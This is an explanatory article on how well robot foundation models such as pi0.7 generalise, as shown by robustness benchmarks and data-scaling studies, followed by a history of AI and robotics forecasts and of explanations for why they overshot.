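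In the best-known test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. *π0.7* (2026), the company's own announcement, reports that the robot completed only part of the task when simply told to do it. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train a model to give the instructions, and with it the robot did about as well as with a live coach.

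This last stage is adaptation rather than OOD generalisation, because the system trained on instructions for the task. But nobody had to do the most laborious part, demonstrating the movements. Earlier models did very badly with the same coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions.

After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer. It also found some from DROID, a public collection of robot data, which show a different type of arm. The company describes these recordings as "quite different" from the test and concludes that the model combined skills in a new way. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the whole task except that the test used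 a sweet potato.

Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to establish what counts as unseen in such a large dataset, because related skills may appear under another label or as part of another task. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since compositional generalisation means recombining familiar skills, and a user only wants the robot to do the job.

As with CLIP and sketches, that is good enough for a user whose task resembles the training data, but not for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance missing from that data. Because of the DROID recordings, the air fryer result is better evidence that the model can transfer skills to a new robot and a new object than that it can work out a new task. Retraining the model without any recordings of air fryers would show how much those recordings contributed.

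A broader experiment tested the value of varied data. Researchers removed the 20% of the data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short tasks they had collected no data for, such as spinning a desk fan. Removing a random 20% lowered performance far less.

### Folding shirts with another robot's arms

The strongest evidence of transfer between bodies comes from folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data with a pair of light arms, and none with the UR5e, a much larger and heavier industrial arm. When its model π0.7 controlled two UR5e arms, it folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. People operating the light arms often tilted the gripper to pin the fabric against the table, but π0.7 made the UR5e arms grasp from straight above, which suits their position better.

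For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt with the UR5e by remote control. The operators had folded shirts with the small robot but never with the UR5e.

| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The operators made three attempts each, without a warm-up. With 30 attempts in total, the uncertainty in their success rate is about 14 percentage points either way, so the near-tie is partly luck. The operators were also using an awkward machine for the first time. They would probably improve with an hour's practice, and they would hardly ever fail with their own hands. Still, the model controlled the same machine, also without practice.

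π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Even with an 80% success rate, a household robot that handles dozens of objects a day would fail several times daily.

All these results come from the company that built and sells the technology. Its employees chose the tasks, set the scoring rules and ran the trials. The papers report failures and weaknesses, but the company has an interest in choosing tasks that its robot can do.

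### When small changes cause failure

University researchers have tested several VLAs in simulation, with much worse results. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, and tested OpenVLA, an open model, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5.

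When objects moved or the task changed, success rates that had been above 90% fell to zero or near zero. The arm often reached for where the object had been in training. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still closed its gripper on the empty space. With the bottle present but the instruction replaced by "xxx", the arm picked up the bottle as usual. One model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do both.

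π0.5 did better than the others in some cases. With objects in new positions, it still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Zhou and colleagues also found that it tolerated about twice as large a displacement before its success rate reached zero.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, each made separately. The table shows the success rates of five of the models, in per cent. One version of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, has no camera on the robot's wrist.

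| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
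| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera or the robot's starting pose lowered success the most, although a person would hardly notice some of them. Rewording the instructions had less effect, but this robustness is misleading, because on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

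In repeated trials with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes also reduced the success rate more than they would if their effects were independent. For example, two independent changes that each leave 80% of the original success rate should together leave 64%.

These failures are typical of shortcut learning. If a scene always comes with the same task, a network can succeed while ignoring the instruction, and if the bottle always stands in the same place, the network can succeed without locating it. The published versions of the models had trained on LIBERO's few scenes, so the results show what a VLA learns from narrow data. They may understate what the same architecture can do. π0.5 is the clearest example, since it could find dishes in kitchens it had never trained in.

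More varied training data fixed some of the problems. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further demonstrations with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in tests with changes to the starting pose. The same software generated the new training data and the tests, so the camera result mostly shows that the model can handle a change once its training includes it.

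Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Physical Intelligence has since reported that π0.7 can follow instructions that contradict its training data. In one task, it put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what it had always done in training. This directly tests whether the model uses its instructions, and the earlier π0.5 and π0.6 did much worse. Another task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, also reversed a pattern in the training data, but π0.7 did it well only when it also received generated pictures of the goal.

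### Do more data help?

Collecting data without a robot is much cheaper. Xiaomi gave people handheld grippers with cameras and recorded over 100,000 hours of them handling objects in homes, shops, offices and factories. A vision-language model described each clip, which took about two weeks. Xiaomi trained a robot model on these recordings, then on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, to teach it to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

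To measure the effect of data, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* compares models trained on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours. More data gave more accurate predictions of people's movements in held-out recordings. With the two smaller amounts, the error eventually rose again as the model overfitted. Increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion weights also helped, but less, so the amount of data seems to be the tighter limit at this scale. Models with better predictions also succeeded more often when they later controlled real robots in unfamiliar rooms. (The comparison stops at a fifth of the full dataset, so it doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours added.)

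In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands rather than a gripper, with estimates of their hand movements. They trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of this video, then trained all of them in the same way on simulated robot demonstrations in tidy scenes. In unfamiliar conditions, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video.

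CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of images in the same way, but the robot result is better evidence of cause and effect because it comes from adding data rather than comparing easy concepts with hard ones. Performance improved faster when the extra hours of data covered new tasks and places than when they repeated the old ones.

The table shows the success rates of two models on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two arms. Both models trained on robot demonstrations from tidy scenes only. The randomised scenes vary things like clutter and lighting.

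| Pretraining | Tidy scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Human video only | 92.08% | 68.88% |
| Human video and robot data | 92.70% | 84.60% |

The two models perform almost equally well in tidy scenes, so a standard test would not have shown the difference. The first model fails about four times as often in randomised scenes as in tidy ones, and the second about twice as often. The robot data may not explain all of the second model's advantage, because that model also receives a picture of the goal.

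Pretraining on human video also helped real robots. When Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth and lighting in four tasks, average success was 67.5% with this pretraining and 2.5% without it. But these robots had trained on the tasks. For a model tested on 20 tasks it had not trained on, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success only from 20.0% to 30.5%. A robot that fails about 70% of the time is still far from useful in a stranger's home.

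### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in a September 2025 essay that video won't teach humanoid robots to use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person picked up and lit a match in about seven seconds, then took roughly four times as long with anaesthetised fingertips. He also argues that deep learning's successes in speech and vision built on decades of work on how to record and prepare the data, and that more video is the wrong data to collect because no comparable tradition exists for touch.

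Some robots handle objects skilfully without a sense of touch, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. π0.7 folds shirts, makes espresso and peels vegetables using only images and the positions of its joints. OpenAI's hand turned its block without using the touch sensors in its fingertips. Cameras can partly make up for the lack of touch, especially cameras close to the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time with the wrist camera alone.

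But Brooks's claim is about dexterity with humanlike hands, and most of this evidence comes from simple grippers with two parallel fingers. These grippers can't roll a coin between their fingers or feel for a key in a pocket, so they avoid much of the problem. OpenAI's hand, which had humanlike fingers, failed four times out of five on the hardest cubes. The scaling studies don't settle the question either, because they never compare equal amounts of data with and without touch. Touch probably matters little for picking up a plate and a great deal for finding the end of a roll of tape, but this is a guess without that comparison.

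### How large is the data gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots have far less experience to learn from than large vision-language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train one of these models.

Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are about 11 years, so the gap is still a factor of nearly 9,000. Ma and colleagues mention another project, Dyna-2, that used a million hours of human video, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 900. If success continued to rise with the logarithm of the data, closing the gap from Xiaomi's level would take almost four more tenfold increases in data. But no one knows whether this trend will continue that far, or whether people can find enough new tasks and places to film.

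The estimate is useful as a warning, but not as a measure of how much data robots need. A VLA starts with a vision-language model that has already trained on web data. Experiments with π0.5 and human video also suggest that an hour of data from a new kitchen is more useful than another hour from a familiar one. Nobody has shown that robots need as much data to learn to move as language models need to learn to write.

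Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, so that they collect data while doing it. π0.7 offers some support for this, since it learned partly from recordings of robots controlled by earlier models. When Ai and colleagues left out those recordings, the robot became less successful, and especially slower, at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The robot had practised all these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot's own experience also prepares it for new ones.

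## What was predicted for general AI and robots, and what happened?

Researchers have predicted general-purpose machines since the 1950s, and the best-known predictions were decades too early. People often repeat these predictions without context or with the wrong date. However, some forecasts of progress in games and language models were far too low.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958, the US Navy demonstrated the *perceptron*, an early neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A second report that month was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

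Like the reporters, Rosenblatt (1958) exaggerated. He wrote in his laboratory's own magazine that a machine would soon appear that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Mark I Perceptron was a room-sized machine that sorted images using 400 light sensors. Later neural networks did learn to recognise images and produce speech and text, but this took more than half a century.

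### Ten years to a chess champion

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had presented the paper at a banquet on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
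|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that people had posed |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | Computers were already composing in 1957, but critics still disagree about the results |
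| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | Computer models became common, but most theories take other forms |

The chess prediction was off by 30 years. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a listener who doubted it from the start. He had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed because he "knew too much about chess". Simon still defended his predictions in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again. His assessment is fair only if the direction of a forecast matters much more than its date.

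### Simon and Minsky on general intelligence

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. By that date, the forecast should have come true by 1980, but machines were still far from being able to do all human work.

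The full passage is less extreme than the quotation. Simon expected people to keep their economic advantage in flexible work in rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. He was largely right about the first, since robots still struggle to work in unfamiliar kitchens.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that time ran out in the 1990s with the problem still unsolved.

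A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and, according to one historian, wrote a long rebuttal. The article is also unreliable in other ways. It misspells the name of the robot it describes (Shakey), calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that the robot could explore the moon alone for months if suitably equipped, although one history of AI says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

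In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years (20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2"). In 1962 he estimated that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

The famous optimistic predictions are a poor sample of what experts believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser points out that most early publications gave no timetable, and that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

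### The Lighthill report and the Fifth Generation

In 1973, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain using computers, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw value in the first two but thought that work on general-purpose robots had been disappointing and had not connected them.

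His main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. A robot that considers ten possible actions at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10 billion after ten. A program can search all the options in a small artificial world, but its success there is little evidence of how it would do in a real one.

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was right that the robots of his time were far from general, and robots remained so for decades. But his report mainly assessed past work and set no deadline to check it against.

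In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners hoped for machines that could hold conversations, translate and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. By 1992 the project had built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but it had missed its more ambitious goals, and industry had little use for the machines.

Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement of the 1980s was about *expert systems*, which apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, rather than about human-level intelligence. Some of these systems worked. By 1986, one that checked computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers had also become more careful, and at a panel discussion in 1984 they warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter".

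### Radiologists

In 2016, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would clearly be better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Software now helps read many scans, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and many can't find enough. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

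Even that narrower claim is hard to judge, because a network that matches radiologists on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's.

### Driverless cars

Car companies gave much more exact dates. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for taxi services by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen had passed their deadlines, and he counts none of those as fulfilled, even late.

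That count depends on what "driverless" means. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks objects that cars that get stuck rely on advice from remote staff, who don't steer but can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or to turn left instead of right. The companies don't publish how often this happens. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles.

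During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day. The cars could treat dark lights as stop signs, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. The arrangement had worked in smaller power cuts, when fewer cars sent requests at once.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, July 2026) reports that Waymo served five US cities in 2025, with an estimated 1,800 cars that August. Brooks expects it to keep its promise of serving ten by the end of 2026, though it pulled back from driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox covers smaller areas and isn't yet fully open to the public, and Tesla's taxis still have a person in the car or following behind.

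Brooks discusses only the US, but Baidu also runs driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. Driverless taxi services therefore exist, but only in a limited number of places. The original promise was a private car that could take its owner anywhere, and no company claims to have one.

### Humanoid robots

Musk wrote in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, would produce them in large numbers for other companies in 2026. Brooks mentions another chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes.

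At the start of 2026, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies had not shown their robots doing any practical work. He added that the robots were unsafe to stand near when they walked, couldn't get up after a fall and ran for only minutes on a battery. The companies' plans for customers' homes relied on a person operating the robot remotely.

Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved containers in a US warehouse under a commercial contract since 2024, so "no practical work" is an overstatement. But Agility's chief technology officer told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. In July 2026, Brooks still knew of no robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. He said the homes in company videos were film sets with wide, clear paths.

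In 2026, humanoids are mostly limited to trials and a few narrow warehouse jobs. The robots that put away dishes in unfamiliar homes had wheels and simple grippers, so they don't count towards the promises made about humanoids, though they may do more of the useful work.

### Forecasts that were too low

Sceptics about computer chess were right for a long time. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could do little except play chess.

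Go seemed much harder for computers than chess because it has far more possible moves. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

The blog Planned Obsolescence concludes that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. In one of the clearest cases, forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 expected progress but underestimated it. They predicted that the best model would solve 12.7% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, by June 2022, and it solved 50.3%. But they overestimated image classifiers' accuracy on pictures altered to cause mistakes, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

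The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Those questions all predate ChatGPT, so the direction of the error may have changed since.

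### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted dates for a long list of technologies in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), and he has reviewed the predictions every year since. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows some of the predictions about AI and robots.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
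| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo is aiming for 10 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 or later | Waymo comes close in San Francisco |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | No demonstration |
| A laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 or later | No demonstration |
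| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 or later | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

Brooks says his predictions held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. Many readers thought him very pessimistic in 2018. On driverless cars and household robots, he was much closer than the executives.

But he grades himself, and a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon. He therefore gets full marks for the parcel robot, even though he now doubts that anyone will demonstrate one this decade. In July 2026 he also settled seven predictions before their dates arrived.

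Some of his grades are debatable. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked like what he had predicted for 2032 or later. He doesn't count this as a mistake, because Waymo has remote staff and is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops, but a stricter grader might. He also counts language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, although he explains that they are deep networks. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and claims credit only for the timing and for saying that the key paper already existed.

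The surprise that Brooks describes at most length is how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew, from a total of 46 when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later. He also expected more progress on robots for the home and for elderly people than there has been. Brooks has a stake in some of these questions, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots.

In Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he set out what he expects by 1 January 2036:

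- Robots in everyday use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands, and walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.
- Waymo and Zoox will determine whether driverless cars succeed in the US, and profits will depend on how often people have to intervene.
- Language models will need a lot of surrounding software to keep them under control, and it will be important that they can explain which data led to an answer.
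- Researchers will have several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, mainly for materials science and physics.

These predictions will be harder to grade than the 2018 list. Brooks gives no test for when a robot's hands are no longer "pathetic", whereas anyone can count the cities with driverless taxis.

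## How do researchers explain the overstated expectations?

Most explanations for the failed forecasts concern how people interpret a machine's successes. Critics proposed several of these explanations long ago, and they are easier to test now that machines can do some of the things the critics used as examples.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers counted every improvement, however trivial, as progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. He called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats an analogy by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey slightly closer to the moon, but it can't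 go higher than the top of the tree. Programs that rely on search reach a similar limit because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described.

Dreyfus had made a more specific case in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people don't solve problems by working through explicit options. A good chess player notices where the opponent is weak and only then calculates moves, whereas the programs of the time had to start by searching. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, expected to find the report poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked its argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots can now play table tennis against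 amateurs, so Papert was right on this point, but it was peripheral to Dreyfus's case.

Chess fits Dreyfus's charge well. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue then won with fast search, but it could do little besides play chess. Expert systems also fit the charge, because, as Mitchell explains, their rules left out the common sense that human experts used without noticing, so the systems often failed in new situations.

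GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is a harder case. Mitchell lists a description of it as a "step toward general intelligence" alongside similar claims about Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. Larger models built similarly have since written working software and proved open conjectures. They may never become generally intelligent, but GPT-3 was clearly a step towards much broader skills. It is a fallacy to assume that a method will work on harder problems just because it worked on an easy one, but pointing this out doesn't show that the method will fail.

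Dreyfus's 1965 arguments also don't carry over directly to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following explicit rules. AlphaGo's network picks out promising moves before any search, which is close to what Dreyfus said chess programs lacked. In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a different objection to networks, which has held up better than the ping-pong argument. They argued that many rules fit any set of examples, and that a network may have to resemble a human brain in size and structure before it generalises in ways that people find appropriate. This is the problem of inductive bias.

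### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that the senses and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin addition. People don't notice how much work their brains do when they cross a crowded room, so they expect it to be easy for a machine.

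Some early researchers underestimated perception in this way. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon as saying that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, which is about the time it takes to recognise your mother. The later history of chess programs and household robots also fits the paradox.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, and that it describes which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. The table shows how their choice of problems could create the pattern.

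| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling day from night in a photograph | Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen |
| **Hard for people** | Chess | Predicting next year's share prices |

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for machines, with 250 in each of the four combinations. Difficulty for people is then unrelated to difficulty for machines. Researchers may ignore the tasks that are easy for both because they are dull, and the tasks that are hard for both because they seem hopeless. The remaining 500 tasks all fit the paradox, since each is easy for one group and hard for the other.

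Narayanan also says that Moravec's paradox can't predict which problems will be hard for AI, and its record supports him. In 2021, Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that are easy for people but very hard for machines, yet chatbots could do it fairly well within two years. The deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng had proposed nearly the opposite rule in 2016, that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Each rule fits some tasks, such as recognising a face for Ng's and catching a falling glass for Moravec's.

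Levermore (2023) compared later progress with what AI experts had predicted in a 2016 survey. In his judgement, text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The results for coding and robotics fit the paradox, but the result for games doesn't. The shortage of recorded movements and the difficulty of sensing contact already explain much of the slow progress in robotics, without a general law about what is easy for people.

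### Misleading names and missing bodies

Mitchell attributes overconfidence in AI to four fallacies. One is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, and another is the belief that what is easy for people is also easy for machines. The other two concern the words people use for AI and the role of the body.

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised *wishful mnemonics*, names that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it understands. Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks. When software beat paid workers on tests with names like "reading comprehension", headlines said computers were becoming better readers than people, although the tests covered a narrow form of reading and often allowed shortcuts.

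More recent benchmarks have the same problem. Models answered many questions on tests of image understanding without seeing the images, so the tests measured less than their name implied. Names can also make people expect too little. Someone who thinks of a language model as "autocomplete" might not expect it to prove a theorem. Names can't explain every bad forecast, though, because Simon's chess prediction was clear about what the computer would do.

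The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. If it were, one could estimate the brain's computing power, wait for computers to match it and then write the software. Mitchell objects that human thought depends on the body and emotions. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors.

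This is evidence about how people think, and a machine might do the same task differently. Language models can write programs and prove theorems without a body, so those skills don't require one. The objection is stronger for physical work, where touch may matter a great deal.

### Performance and competence

Brooks offered another explanation in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He argued that when a machine performs one task well, people assume it has the broader competence they would expect of a person. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you good directions, for example, you assume she can also tell you how to pay on the bus. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that it isn't edible. Brooks wrote that the image-labelling software of the time had no chance of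 answering questions about either.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had made the same point about chess. Programs could beat any human player but couldn't explain why a type of move is good, so a student could learn from them only by playing against them. He also expected an image labeller to accept a grotesque collage of body parts as a baby, because it didn't check how the parts fitted together.

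Current multimodal models can answer the Frisbee questions, but the mistake that example illustrates still occurs. Many language models with high benchmark scores failed to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. Robot arms that succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks reached for a bottle that researchers had removed. A person with the same scores would rarely make these errors.

Brooks's distinction and Mitchell's fallacies both concern generalisation. Observers see a system do well on one set of inputs and assume that its skill extends as far as a person's would. This assumption usually holds for people, because anyone who can describe the photograph has also handled objects, eaten food and been to a park. A network lacks that experience and may have used different cues, so observers who judge it by what they know of people are applying a rule outside the conditions where they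 learned it.

The same reasoning can lead to forecasts that are too low. Someone who sees a model fail a child's puzzle may conclude that it can't do advanced mathematics, since a person who failed the puzzle probably couldn't. This reasoning explains why people misjudge machines, but it leads to overstated expectations only when they judge by a model's successes.

Brooks gives some reasons unrelated to generalisation. One is careless extrapolation. The storage on the largest iPod sold for $400 or less grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and would have reached about 160,000 by 2017 if it had kept doubling every year. The top iPhone in 2017 had 256 gigabytes, because few people needed more. Another reason is that physical equipment lasts a long time. Many of the ordinary cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040, however good driverless cars become. This long lifespan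 helps explain why robots and driverless cars spread slowly, but not why nobody has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any home.

### What do studies of past forecasts show?

A few famous forecasts are weak evidence, so researchers have collected larger samples. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and reduced each to a single date. Their results did not support the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

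Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and thought this unsurprising because experts get almost no feedback on such predictions.

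Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that the comparison with non-experts was mistaken because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the forecaster was an expert. Brooks, Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

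| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
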